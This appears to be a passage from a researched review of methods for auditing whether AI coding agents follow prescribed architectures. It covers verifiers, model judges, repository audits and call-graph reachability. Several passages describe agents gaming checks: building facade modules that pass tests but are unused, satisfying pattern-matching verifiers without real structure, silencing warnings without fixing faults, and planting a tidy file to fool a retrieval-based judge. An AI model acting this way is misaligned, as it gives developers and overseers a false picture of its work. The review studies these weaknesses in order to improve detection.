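Scores fall by an average of 30 percentage points from the first column to the last. To save money, MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 were tested on only 16 of the 80 tasks. GPT-5.2's score recovered when the third requirement, the ORM, was added, perhaps because it made clearer how the program should access its data. All of these models now have stronger successors, so the loss may differ for current agents.

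Prescribing a database lowered agents' scores more than prescribing the layered architecture. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect and found that requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points, SQLite by 14, the layered architecture by 9 and the ORM by about 1. Scores also varied by framework. Averaged over three models, agents passed about half of the assertions with Express, Koa or Flask, but only 24% with FastAPI and 19% with Hono.

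Another 20 tasks started from existing Conduit backends that already had layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM. The researchers removed a feature, such as comments, and asked the agent to restore it. The best combination, GPT-5.2 in OpenHands, passed the full test suite on 11 of the 20 tasks. Agents therefore also struggle when they work within a structure somebody else built, though these tasks do not show how much of the difficulty comes from the structure.

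### What the verifiers accept

In the 80 tasks, a run scored zero if it failed a structural check, however many assertions it passed. Three programs called verifiers did these checks by searching the text of the agent's code, without running it.

The architecture verifier assigns files to layers by folder name and accepts alternative names, so `handlers`, `routers` and `views` all count as routes. At least three of the four layers must be present, and no file may import from a layer above its own. The database verifier checks for signs of the prescribed database, such as a connection address, and for the absence of the other database. The ORM verifier requires only one sign of the prescribed library.

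An agent could easily pass these checks without following the prescribed architecture. The ORM verifier passes a Python project if SQLAlchemy, the ORM for those tasks, appears in the list of packages to install. Dente and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could import SQLAlchemy and still write raw SQL. The instructions also allowed only the services to use the repositories, but a route that imports a repository directly would pass, because the verifier that checks imports between layers reports only those that point upwards. It also doesn't check that each layer does anything, so an agent could put all its logic in the routes and leave unused functions in the other folders.

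Of the runs that passed the tests under structural demands, at most 0.7% failed a verifier, so at most 0.7% were false positives, meaning code that a verifier wrongly rejected. (Dente and colleagues call these errors false negatives, because they count a pass as the positive result.) The researchers did not check the accepted code by hand, so the rate of false negatives, meaning facades that the verifiers accepted, is unknown.

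Without the verifiers, the average loss would have been 28 points instead of 30, so nearly all of the decline comes from backends that didn't work rather than working backends with the wrong structure. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify the 194 failed runs of Qwen3-Coder-Next in Mini-SWE-Agent, and it attributed 71% to logic errors and only 1% to violated constraints.

This result looks very different from the table experiment, where the audit flagged 20 of 48 cells. One reason may be that the verifiers are more lenient. Another may be that these agents could not run the test suite, which the researchers ran in a separate stage after the agents had finished. In the table experiment, too, agents without access to the tests almost always wrote the library code that the task asked for. The two studies are consistent with agents building facades mainly when they can see their test results,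 but neither isolates that cause.

The verifiers take very little computation to run because they only match text patterns. Most of the computation went into building the software. The average run took in 1.0 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) when only a framework was prescribed, and 3.1 million when all three further demands were added.

### Checks that the agent runs as it works

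Since agents lose track of a prescribed structure, it might help to give them the prescription in a form they can run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSpec*, tried this in July 2026. For each part of a requested feature, a model plans a chain of functions and classes from the entry point to the visible result. It then writes three types of structural check:

- Each planned function or class exists.
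- Neighbors in the chain have the planned relation, such as a call.
- The planned data passes from each one to the next.

The data check can in principle detect code that is called but has no effect, which a reachability check misses. The model also writes checks of the code's behavior. The agent revises its code until all the checks pass or its budget runs out.

The structural checks may have helped a little. On 30 tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent passed an average of 70.7% of the benchmark's tests with both kinds of check and 66.6% without the structural ones. Each figure has a standard deviation of more than five points, so the difference could easily be chance. The structural checks raised the cost of a task from $0.16 to $0.18.

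Canedo cites a much larger gain from the same paper, 71.8% against 43.8%. That comparison covers only tasks with instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words. It also compares the two kinds of check combined against a written version of the same design, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the structural checks.

Wang and colleagues do not report how often the model's checks were wrong. A mistaken check could make the agent rewrite sound code, and a weak one could miss a facade. The agent also has an incentive to satisfy the checks with as little work as possible, because it can stop once they pass. The benchmark scores only behavior, so it can't show whether this happened.

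### An automated checker and a model judge

Canedo's August 2026 experiment compared two ways of judging the software's structure after it was built. Six models each built the task management system three times from each of five descriptions of the same architecture, for 90 trials in total. The descriptions were ordinary prose, diagrams with numbered constraints, a formal description of the web interface in the OpenAPI format, a hierarchical model of the components in C4 notation, and TypeScript contracts, which declare each service's functions in code and list the rules.

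An automated checker gave each result a compliance percentage. Components, communication, constraints and web routes counted for 20% each, and data ownership and file layout for 10% each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 also read the code and scored it from 1 to 10 on four qualities, including whether it met the stated constraints.

The format of the description had little effect on Sonnet 4.6, whose average scores from the judge ranged from 8.33 to 8.50. It affected weaker models more. Gemini 2.5 Flash built a third of the 25 routes from prose and all of them from TypeScript contracts. With three trials per combination, Canedo treats these patterns as exploratory.

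The compliance percentage and the judge's constraint score had a correlation of only 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For example, with TypeScript contracts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs averaged 100% for compliance, but the judge gave them an average overall score of 4.5, the lowest in the experiment.

There are at least three reasons for the weak correlation. The compliance percentage includes matters such as missing routes, which have little to do with the constraints. It also varies little, because 14 of the 30 combinations of model and format averaged 100%. Finally, the scores varied from one judge to another. When GPT-5 judged 30 of the trials again, its constraint scores had a correlation of 0.37 with Sonnet's and were 1.27 points higher on average. The number of violations the checker found correlated more strongly with the judge's scores than the percentage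 did, at −0.33 (negative because more violations should mean a lower score).

In 11 of the 90 trials, the checker found no violations but the judge gave 5 or less for constraints. Canedo attributes these cases to arrangements that import rules don't detect. Some programs passed one service to another as an argument, as in the example above, and others had the router carry requests between services. The judge also gave a perfect 10 for constraints to one program in which the checker had detected one service importing another.

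It isn't clear that all 11 programs were unsound, because no person settled the disagreements. Under the design, a comment on a task should notify the person assigned to it, but the comment service doesn't know who that is and may not ask the task service. In some of the highest-scoring programs, the router supplied the missing name. Canedo calls this a clean solution but elsewhere counts coordination by the router among the violations that the checker overlooked. Nobody can measure the error rate of either method until someone decides what the rule means in such cases.

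Three additional runs show a worse weakness in the checker. Sonnet 4.6 received the same features and routes but no architecture. None of the three programs had an event bus, and they kept their data in a shared store. The judge gave them an average of 3 out of 10 for following the architecture, but the checker found no violations and gave them 96.8%. A ban on imports between services detects little in a program that isn't organised around separate services, so a program that ignores the design can still get a high compliance score.

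### Rebuilding a library from its design

Comparing rebuilt software with a known original gives a firmer standard than relying on a judge. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next rebuild 29 Python libraries without seeing their code. In one condition, the agent received a description of the library's purpose. In the other, it also received requirements and an architecture document, which another model had worked out from the original's dependency graph and project files. In both conditions, the agent could run 30% of the tests and had a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests import.

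To compare structures, the researchers excluded the modules on that list and compared the rest. Suppose the original's remaining modules are `cache`, `render` and `export`, and the agent builds `cache`, `render` and `helpers`. Two of the agent's three modules are in the original, so its precision *P* is 2/3. It built two of the original's three, so its recall *R* is also 2/3. The F1 score combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is also 2/3 here.

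With the architecture and requirements, the average F1 score across the 24 libraries that had modules left to discover rose from 0.54 to 0.63 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.05 to 0.15). The share of hidden tests passed rose from 33.7% to 35.8%, which could be chance. Sas and colleagues point out that the test score alone would not have shown the effect of the design.

The finding, from October 2026, is good evidence that structure can change without a noticeable change in test results. It doesn't show that the new modules did useful work, because the F1 score depends only on which modules exist, and an empty file with the right name would raise it. Another measure, of whether the agent grouped functions and classes as the original did, was already high and did not improve.

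The test results also come from unfinished work. In 69% of runs, the agent used all 1,000 steps, and it passed only about half of the tests it could see. A good design might have helped more if the agent had been able to finish.

### Deciding which file belongs to which module

All conformance checks depend on the second of the four steps, which assigns files to modules. In a new project the developer can prescribe the folders, but the agent still determines which rules apply to its code when it chooses where to put a file and what to call it. In the event-bus example, the rule doesn't apply to the helper because its name doesn't end in `-service.ts`. A safer checker would report every file that it can't assign to a module.

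Old systems have the opposite problem, since nobody may remember which module a file was meant for. Researchers spent about two years working with Chrome's developers to build a reference mapping of the browser's files to modules. Jabeen and colleagues tested how much of this work a program could do. A person labeled 5% of the files, with at least 30 and at most about 200 labeled in each system. A neural network then assigned the rest using the names in the code, the folders and the dependency graph.

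The best network assigned an average of 92.2% of files to the correct module across ten systems. It did worse on small modules. When each module counted equally, the average F1 score was 83.5 out of 100. On Chrome, which has 18,343 files and 69 modules, the network assigned 89.5% of files correctly and put about 1,900 in the wrong module.

Errors in the mapping of files to modules can cause wrong verdicts, because each dependency connects two files. If 10.5% of files are in the wrong module and the errors are independent, about 20% of dependencies (1 − 0.895²) involve at least one misplaced file. This is only a rough guide, because not all of these would change a verdict and real errors probably cluster. A misplaced file can make a permitted dependency look forbidden (a false positive) or a forbidden one look permitted (a false negative). Chrome has 284,435 dependencies to check, so even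 a small share of wrong verdicts would give reviewers many to sort out.

The network also needs retraining when files or dependencies change, so Jabeen and colleagues recommend it for periodic reviews rather than for checking each change. None of their ten systems consisted mainly of AI-written code, and nobody knows whether the method would work as well on such code.

An auditor can save effort by mapping only what the question requires. *The Software Reflexion Model Technique* (Murphy, 1996) describes starting with a rough mapping, refining it where the results look wrong and stopping when the model is good enough for the task. *Reengineering with reflexion models* (Murphy and Notkin, 1997) reports that a Microsoft engineer used the technique while reorganising Excel, which then had about 1.2 million lines of code. An audit for facades can map even less, because it needs only the modules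 the developer asked for and the parts of the program that should use them.

### Models as judges of design decisions

Some teams record their architecture as a series of decisions in ordinary language, each with its reasons and consequences. One decision might be that all services must exchange data through a message queue. Turning each decision into a rule takes work, and some, such as those in developers' instruction files for agents, are worded too loosely to check with a simple pattern. A language model could read the decision and the code directly, without a mapping of files to modules.

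*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of checking on 980 architectural decision records from 109 open-source projects. For each decision, a search program retrieved the five code fragments closest to it in meaning. A small model, Marco-o1, then judged whether the code complied, did not comply or gave too little evidence to tell. Three other small models reviewed each answer. These models only had to compare code with a stated decision, unlike reviewers that look for reward hacking.

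The researchers checked a sample of 305 decisions by hand and found that the four models were right in 83% to 91% of cases. The results for violations alone were more uneven:

| Model | Reported violations that were real | Real violations that it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3 | 86% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 | 87% | 85% |
| Mistral NeMo | 75% | 77% |

About 7% of Marco-o1's alarms were false, and it missed about 12% of real violations. These rates would be good for an audit of a whole repository, but they apply only to judgments about the five fragments each model saw. The people who checked the answers saw the same fragments. The instructions told the models to report non-compliance if no fragment showed any trace of the decision. If the search program failed to retrieve the relevant code, a model could therefore report a violation in a compliant project, and the human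 check would confirm it.

The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewing models had seen Marco-o1's answer and its reasons before giving their own. Qwen3's answers, for instance, had a similarity of 0.94 out of 1 to Marco-o1's.

At least one model was wrong in 92 of the 305 cases. The largest group of these, 39 cases, concerned infrastructure and deployment decisions, such as how to package the software and which cloud settings to use. Much of the evidence for such decisions lies outside the source code. The models also tended to give a verdict when the code was insufficient to support one. Marco-o1 recognised only 69% of the cases with insufficient code evidence. Llama 3.1 recognised 92%, but it judged the code insufficient too often.

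All four models were small, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and much stronger ones are now available. A stronger model would probably misread fewer decisions, but it would have the same trouble if it saw only five fragments. An agent that knew how the search worked could write one tidy file that matched the decision's wording and leave the rest of the program as it was. The search would then probably retrieve that file.

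## Checking whole repositories for broken links between files

A conformance check needs a design to compare the code with, and many repositories don't have one. Some rules apply even without a design. If a file imports a package, the package has to exist, and if a program reads a setting, somebody has to supply it. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, July 2026) presents an automated audit based on rules of this kind. The paper uses "patchwork" to mean code whose pieces each look valid but don't fit together.

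### Rules over eight graphs

The audit builds eight graphs of a repository. Four show imports between files, calls between functions, the outside packages the project declares, and the order in which steps can run inside a function. The other four cover configuration settings, resources such as page templates, data schemas (descriptions of the fields in a record), and web routes.

Most of the rules require every reference in the code to lead to a definition. Mothukuri and Parizi sort the violations into eight categories. Ordinary type checkers and code-quality tools do some of the checking, and purpose-built detectors do the rest. Three of these detectors show how the approach works and where it can go wrong.

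#### Undeclared configuration keys

Programs often read passwords and addresses from environment variables, named values that the surrounding system passes to a program at startup. The detector looks for variables that the code needs but that appear nowhere else in the project.

1. Collect every place where the code reads a variable without giving a default, such as `os.environ["TAX_KEY"]` in Python or `process.env.TAX_KEY` in TypeScript.
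2. Drop the places where the code handles a missing value, for example by testing for the key first.
3. Collect the names in the project's configuration files, including `.env`, `.env.example` and `docker-compose.yml`.
4. Report each remaining place whose variable is not among those names.

Reading a missing variable this way stops a Python program, but a TypeScript program gets the value `undefined` and keeps running until something needs the real value.

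An agent could silence the detector's warning by adding the line `TAX_KEY=` to `.env.example` or by making the code fall back on an empty string, but the program would still have no key.

#### Invented packages

Language models sometimes import packages that don't exist. To find them, the detector goes through a project's imports and skips the language's standard library, the project's own modules and anything in the manifest, the file that lists the packages to install. It looks up the remaining names in the public registry, which is PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript and TypeScript. It reports a package as hallucinated if the registry doesn't have it and as undeclared if it does. Both results count as "dependency hallucination", although an undeclared package is real and only missing from the manifest.

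The detector does not look up package names that are in the manifest. If an agent invented a package and declared it there, the detector would miss the mistake, which would surface only when somebody tried to install the project.

False positives arise because a Python package can have a different name from the module it provides. For example, code that imports `yaml` needs the package PyYAML. The detector assumes that the two names match, so it can wrongly flag a project that correctly declares PyYAML. Mothukuri and Parizi acknowledge the problem but don't measure it.

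For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models in April 2026 and counted the packages the models had invented. Early versions of the paper compared names with fixed lists from 2025 and counted the import names of real packages as inventions. In November 2026, Churilov corrected this and checked the names against the live registries, and every model's rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 mentions removed were import names of real packages.

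The corrected rates are still 3.6% to 5.0% of all package mentions, so the fault is worth looking for. But a registry entry does not prove a package is the right one. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names the models had invented, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

Running the program is an alternative to comparing names. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) tried to run 300 agent-written projects, each in a clean environment with only the packages it declared. Such a run fails if the program tries to load a missing package, whatever the module is called, but somebody has to install and start every project.

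#### Missing login guards

A guard is code that runs before a route and blocks users who lack permission. If nearly all invoice routes require a login and one does not, the exception is probably a mistake. The detector groups routes by the resource in their address, such as `/invoices`, and skips groups that are normally public, such as login pages. In each remaining group of at least four routes, it finds the most common guard. If at least 90% of the routes have that guard, the detector reports any route that can change data but lacks the guard.

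The 90% threshold makes the minimum group size of four irrelevant, because the detector can't report a missing guard in a group of fewer than ten routes. Suppose the shop has five invoice routes, to list, read, create, change and delete invoices, and only the delete route lacks the login guard. The guard covers four of five routes, or 80%, so the detector reports nothing. In a group of *n* routes with one unguarded, the share is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which reaches 90% only when *n* is at least 10. With two unguarded routes, the group needs at least 20.

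The detector found nothing in any of the code that Mothukuri and Parizi examined. They suggest that most of the AI-built projects apply one guard to the whole application rather than to each route, which leaves no inconsistency to detect. A second reason is that the detector's arithmetic prevents it from ever reporting a resource with only the five usual operations.

A count of zero therefore doesn't mean no guards were missing. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, October 2026) tested several tools on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source applications. CodeQL and Semgrep, two established scanners, found none of them. A system of language-model agents found 19 by going through the routes one at a time, inferring what each should guarantee and looking for a request that would break that guarantee. An agent with the same model but without this procedure found three. A model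 that checked the multi-agent system's reports confirmed 51% of them.

Counting guards also can't show whether a guard restricts anyone. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a business-intelligence platform that checks whether a user may delete an access token before deleting it. The check treats whoever makes the request as the token's owner, so it approves everyone. Any user can therefore delete another user's token if they know its identifier. The check resembles the inert modules that Chen and colleagues found, which ran every time but changed nothing.

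### What the audit found in 336 answers and 43 repositories

Mothukuri and Parizi first tried the audit on code from the August and October 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now more than two years old. They took 60 tasks from the history of ten established open-source projects in Python and TypeScript. The models received the task description alone, with a few files from the same folder, with ten similar files retrieved by a search, or with the files the task actually concerned. GPT-4o did all 60 tasks under the first two conditions and 36 under the others, while Claude did 36 under all four, for 336 answers in total. The models wrote code in response to a prompt and did not run and revise it as a coding agent would. An agent that tried to start its program might have noticed an invented package or a missing key.

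The researchers then ran the audit on 43 public repositories whose code came largely from AI tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

| What is broken | Findings in 336 answers | Findings in 43 repositories | Hand check of the 336 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file, return value or data field | 29 | 270 | no |
| Mismatch between files that must agree | 18 | 5 | no |
| Undeclared configuration key | 12 | 148 | all confirmed |
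| Invented or undeclared package | 3 | 474 | all confirmed |
| Call to a function that isn't there | 3 | 177 | all confirmed |
| Name that leads nowhere | 2 | 62 | all confirmed |
| Faulty control flow, such as unreachable steps | 0 | 16 | – |
| Missing login guard | 0 | 0 | – |
| Total | 67 | 1,152 | 20 of 67 |

The 67 findings come from 42 of the 336 answers (12.5%). The two models had similar rates but different faults. GPT-4o produced all 18 mismatches between files and all eight findings about packages, calls and names, while Claude produced 22 of the 29 findings in the first row. Although the audit covers links between files, that row includes functions that should return a value but have a path that returns none, which is a fault inside a single function.

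More context did not reduce the number of findings. Every 100 answers produced about 8 findings with the description alone, 18 with neighboring files, 33 with retrieved files and 25 with the right files. The last two conditions covered fewer tasks, so the comparison is rough. The right files did seem to help with configuration, since none of the 12 undeclared keys came from that condition.

The paper reports the highest "incidence" rate, 44.6%, for tasks that cut across the whole project, compared with 13.4% for tasks in several files and 16.1% for tasks in one file. These rates match the number of findings divided by the number of answers (25/56, 15/112 and 27/168), and one answer can contain several findings. They cannot be the shares of answers with a fault, because all three exceed the overall share of 12.5%.

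Strict type checking caught two of the 67 findings. Tests, two security scanners and a set of simple text searches caught none. The remaining 65 support the claim that the audit detects faults other checks miss, but the comparison favors the audit because it covers only faults the audit reported. Nobody counted the faults that the tests caught and the audit missed. The researchers also examined the code before building the environments it would run in, and they don't explain how much of each test suite could run at that point.

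The audit reported at least one finding in 35 of the 43 public repositories. Mothukuri and Parizi conclude that such failures are prevalent wherever language models write code with little supervision. They did not run the audit on comparable repositories written by people, so the figures don't show how many of the findings are due to AI.

### Eleven findings in one web application

The paper's main example is hypertropher-app, a public web application built with AI tools on the Next.js framework. Its 72 files passed strict type checking and a security scan, but the audit reported 11 failures.

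In seven places, the code reads one of four environment variables that no configuration file in the repository declares. Three are for Supabase, a database service, and the fourth is a key for Google Maps. According to the paper, all four variables will be undefined when the program runs.

An environment variable with no value in the repository may still get one from the company that hosts the application. Vercel, a popular host for Next.js applications, describes such variables in its help page *Managing environment variables* as "configured outside your source code". The default Next.js template keeps all `.env` files out of the repository, and Next.js warns developers that they should almost never commit these files, which often contain secrets. When a program reads a variable, Next.js checks the values supplied by the host before any `.env` file.

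One of the four variables may have been set automatically. Supabase's *Vercel Marketplace* lists `NEXT_PUBLIC_SUPABASE_URL` among the settings that the service copies into a connected Vercel project. The other three are not on the list, but a developer can enter them by hand. Hypertropher-app imports Vercel's analytics code, so Vercel is a plausible host, but the import doesn't prove that the keys are there. To find out, an auditor would have to check the host's settings, which are not in the repository.

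The seven findings do show that the repository's configuration files don't list the keys that someone copying it would need. A developer could fix this by adding an `.env.example` file that lists the key names without their values. "Undocumented" would describe the fault better than "undefined".

The eighth finding is an import of `@vercel/analytics/next`. Vercel tells developers to install the package `@vercel/analytics` and import from this path inside it, but the paper describes the whole path as a package missing from the manifest. Either the developer forgot to declare `@vercel/analytics`, or the detector raised a false alarm by comparing the whole path with the names in the manifest. The second possibility is worth checking because the application passed TypeScript's strict type checking, which normally rejects an import it can't find.

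Two more findings concern supposed functions, `loadingCities` and `previewUrl`, that don't return a value on some paths. The names sound more like data than functions, so these findings also need checking. The last finding is dead code after a `return` statement, which is untidy but has no effect. The published description doesn't make clear whether any of the 11 findings would cause a problem for the application's users.

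### How much the precision figure covers

Precision is the share of an audit's reports that are correct. The paper's results table lists all 67 findings as true positives, but the researchers individually checked only the 20 about configuration keys, packages, calls and names. All 20 were correct by the audit's own rules. A finding about a configuration key, for example, was correct if the repository did not declare that key. The check did not establish that the program would fail in use.

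Even on those terms, 20 out of 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level if the findings are independent, and some probably aren't. The detector for invented packages passes its list of missing modules to the detectors for calls and names. If a file imports an invented package and calls one of its functions, the audit can report the import twice, as a missing package and as an unresolved name, and report the call as a nonexistent function. The eight findings in these three categories could therefore come from three bad imports, and their distribution across the four conditions fits this. That would leave 15 independent findings and raise the bound to 18%.

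Counting the same fault more than once matters more in the public repositories, where the three categories account for 713 of the 1,152 findings. If every finding about a call or a name repeats one about a package, there are 239 fewer separate faults than findings.

The researchers looked for patterns of false positives among the other 47 findings in the controlled experiment, added filters to remove them, and repeated the process. They consulted the formal rules in borderline cases. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but it can't show how accurate the tool is, because the filters were fitted to the same data. An independent test would need new code and judges who hadn't worked on the filters. The researchers plan to run such a test.

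One of the rules for files that must agree shows why the check is needed. As printed, the rule reports middleware (code that processes requests on their way to a route) as disconnected if the application registers it but no file with routes imports it. Middleware that applies to a whole application doesn't need such an import, and the researchers believe that most of the public projects protect their routes this way. Their filters may remove these false alarms, since this category had only five findings in the public repositories, but nobody has published the check.

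The paper doesn't report precision for the 1,152 findings in the public repositories. Those projects differ from the ten established ones on which the researchers refined their filters, so the precision could be quite different. The description of the results also contains an error. The paper names hypertropher-app, with 11 findings, and a stock-trading program, with 92, as the two repositories with the most findings, but the remaining 1,049 are spread over 33 repositories, so at least one of those must have 32 or more.

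### Running times

The audit takes a median of 47 milliseconds per file. At that rate, the largest repository, with 435 files and 70,000 lines of code, would take about 20 seconds. It actually took 233 seconds, or about half a second per file. The two figures are consistent because a few very slow files can raise the total without changing the median, so the median is a poor guide to how long the audit of a large project will take.

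Building the graphs accounts for 99.8% of the time per file, and all the detectors together need less than a millisecond. Four minutes is acceptable for a check that runs before each release. If the time per file stayed the same, a project with 18,000 files would take almost three hours. The researchers recommend the audit only for repositories of moderate size.

Reviewing the findings takes longer than running the program. The 35 repositories with findings had an average of 33 each. At five minutes per finding, a developer would need nearly three hours to review an average one of these repositories, and would spend some of that time on keys that the host already supplies.

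### Code that is connected but badly organised

Links between files can all work and still make a program hard to change. Programmers call signs of this problem code smells. *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, May 2026) examines smells in programs built by MetaGPT, a system in which several language-model agents take roles such as architect and engineer. The agents ran on Qwen-Coder 480B and built five applications, including a bookstore and a Pacman game, at four levels of complexity each. The researchers checked the programs with PyExamine, a tool that detects smells in Python code.

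The agents split their code into files, as instructed, but often scattered related behavior across them, which the researchers call a "modular mirage". Programs with more lines of code also had more architectural smells, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The researchers infer that an agent's architecture decays as its program grows. But the correlation uses the total number of smells, and a longer program has more places for them to occur, so smells per thousand lines would be a better test.

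The researchers also conclude that more detailed prompts don't help, because the number of smells did not differ significantly between the four prompt levels. But the more complex prompts mostly asked for extra features, such as coins and menus in a game, and gave no further guidance on architecture. With only 20 programs, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

PyExamine also makes mistakes. In a separate experiment with short programs, it flagged frequent use of `range()`, Python's ordinary way of counting through a loop, as a design problem. Zhu and colleagues excluded that measure and one other from their conclusions about the short programs, but they still used the tool on the larger ones and don't report a similar check of its findings there.

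### A complete module that nobody uses

A facade is different from a broken link or a smell. In the tax shop, `tax.py` exists, all the imports resolve and every function returns a value, so the three detectors would find nothing wrong, even though the checkout page doesn't use the module. The same is true of the column-resizing service in GPT's table library. These rules start from a reference and check whether its target exists. To find a facade, an auditor has to start from the module the developer requested and check whether anything refers to it.

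*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) found that coding agents leave required packages out of their manifests and also list packages that the code doesn't need. The detector for invented packages starts from the code's imports, so it can report the missing packages but not the unneeded ones, which are never imported.

The audit looks for dead code only within functions. It starts at the beginning of each function and checks which steps can run from there. `tax_due` would pass, since every step in it can run once something calls it. The audit already builds a call graph, so it could also search for functions that can't be reached from the program's entry points, if the graph is complete enough.

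## Python functions judged unreachable that nevertheless ran

A search for unused modules works only if the call graph is complete enough. In October 2026, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested this on two Python programs. They listed the functions that a call graph showed as unreachable, then ran the programs and found that most of those functions executed.

The two programs were asciinema, which records and replays terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which uses search engines to find a website's subdomains. The researchers' own pipeline, SourceLens, uses Joern, an open-source code analysis tool, to build a call graph from the source, and then searches that graph. The search started from every function named `main` and from the code that runs when Python loads a file. Starting from more than the real entry point can only reduce the number of functions judged unreachable.

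| | asciinema | Sublist3r |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the program | 134 | 98 |
| Judged unreachable | 123 | 24 |
| Judged unreachable, but ran | 113 | 19 |
| Judged unreachable and did not run | 10 | 5 |

The project's own integration script ran 86 of the 113 asciinema functions. The other 27 ran only in scenarios that the researchers wrote after seeing the verdicts, some of which targeted particular functions. Those 27 still count as evidence against the verdicts, because a function that runs is reachable even if the scenario was written to run it. A newer release of Joern produced different graphs but the same verdicts.

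SourceLens filters security warnings from the scanner Semgrep. If it labels the function containing the flagged code "not reachable", it removes the warning from human review. It applied that label to five of the six warnings in the two programs, but all five concerned functions that ran. Hiding these warnings was a false negative, whereas the same mistake in a facade audit would be a false positive.

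The error shares in the table, 92% and 79%, are not typical rates for Python, because the researchers chose these two programs where Joern's call graph differed from one drawn by hand. Both programs come from a benchmark of five projects with hand-drawn call graphs. In a third project, both graphs showed the same 23 functions as unreachable, and the researchers did not run it. The other two had entry points that the search could not use properly.

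Agreement between graphs is weak evidence that a function is unreachable, though. In asciinema, 66 functions were unreachable in both the hand-drawn graph and Joern's, and 57 of them ran. The people who drew the graph spent about ten hours per project, but they may not have counted some less obvious kinds of call.

### Calls that don't look like calls

Most of the missing arrows come from ordinary Python. Here are four examples, in the style of the tax shop:

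```
# A class passed as a value
for Rule in [NorthTax, SouthTax]:
    Rule().apply(basket)

# A method on a stored object
self.taxes = tax.Calculator()
self.taxes.tax_due(amount)

# A with block
with Receipt() as receipt:
    receipt.add(basket)

# A property read
total = basket.subtotal + basket.tax
```

In the first example, `Rule` stands for a different class on each pass through the loop. To draw the arrows, a tool has to work out what the list contains and carry that information to the line that uses it. Sublist3r's `main` function creates its search-engine objects this way, which accounts for most of the arrows missing from its graph.

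In the second example, the tool has to track which class the object in `self.taxes` belongs to. In the researchers' small test programs, Joern missed this kind of call when the class came from another file, where a reusable module would normally be.

The third and fourth examples run functions without a visible call. Python runs a method named `__enter__` at the start of a `with` block and one named `__exit__` at the end. Reading `basket.tax` runs a function if the programmer has marked `tax` as a property, though it looks like reading stored data.

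The researchers recorded the calls between the programs' own functions and found 73 in asciinema that were missing from Joern's graph. Of these, 18 were method calls on objects, 16 came from `with` blocks, 13 were property reads and 7 involved classes passed as values. The rest included constructor calls, which create an object from a class, and calls that passed through outside libraries.

A few arrows depended on whether a class name was capitalized. All seven observed constructor calls to classes with capitalized names had an arrow, but nine of the eleven to classes with lower-case names had none. Python programmers usually capitalize class names, and Joern apparently relies on that habit when it can't otherwise identify a class. A module that does run could therefore look unreachable because the agent gave its classes lower-case names.

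### Four arrows that hide 50 functions

A missing arrow also cuts off everything below it. When somebody starts a recording in asciinema, the program goes through code like this:

```
# __main__.py
parser.set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)
command = args.cmd(args)
command.execute()

# recorder.py
def record(path, record=pty.record):
    record(path)
```

The first part stores a class under the name `cmd`, creates an object from it and runs its `execute` method. Joern's graph has no arrow from here to the recording command, so the search stops near the top of the program. Further down, the recording function is the default value of a parameter, and the graph has no arrow to it either.

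Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski restored the missing arrows one at a time, always choosing the one that made the largest number of executed functions reachable. The first three reconnected the playback and recording commands and made 27 functions reachable. The fourth, from `recorder.record` to `pty.record`, added another 23, bringing the total to 50 of the 113 functions wrongly judged unreachable. The other 63 needed 46 more arrows, most of which recovered a single function each. In Sublist3r, one arrow from `main` to a search-engine class recovered 11 of the 19 functions.

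Adding arrows for one kind of missing call is often not enough to make a function reachable. Adding only the arrows for calls through values, such as stored objects and classes in lists, made 67 of the 113 asciinema functions reachable. Adding only those for implicit calls, such as `with` blocks and property reads, made 10 reachable. Another 35 needed more than one kind of arrow, because several were missing on the path to them.

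False positives in a facade audit therefore come in clusters. One line near the entry point can make a whole feature look dead. A reviewer who gets 50 reports from the same part of a program should first look at the topmost functions in that part and work out how the program would start them. Reading the 50 functions one by one would take much longer and might never reveal the line responsible.

### When the verdict is "unknown"

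SourceLens has a third verdict for cases where the graph may be incomplete. An "unknown" function stays in human review. A rule changes "not reachable" to "unknown" if any of these signs is present:

- The function's name begins with an underscore, which in Python marks private functions and special ones such as `__enter__`.
- The target is a class and the search reached none of its methods, or its name suggests a role in a framework, such as "plugin" or "adapter".
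- No arrow leads to or from the target.
- The target's file has fewer than half as many arrows as functions.
- The whole graph has almost no arrows.

The rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r. Without its check on names, it would have changed only 14 in asciinema and none in Sublist3r. It changed none of the five verdicts that had hidden security warnings. Those functions have ordinary names and ordinary connections to their neighbors. The missing arrow is several calls above them, and the rule doesn't check that far up.

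A useful rule should also leave correct verdicts unchanged, but the study could hardly measure this because only 15 of the functions judged unreachable never ran, and some of those may be reachable by other means. The rule changed the verdict for 3 of the 10 in asciinema and 2 of the 5 in Sublist3r. Those shares are lower than for the functions that ran, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. When the researchers treated every public function as an entry point, as is common for libraries, only functions whose names start with an underscore could be judged unreachable. The rule then changed every verdict, including all 5,322 in a collection of vulnerable packages.

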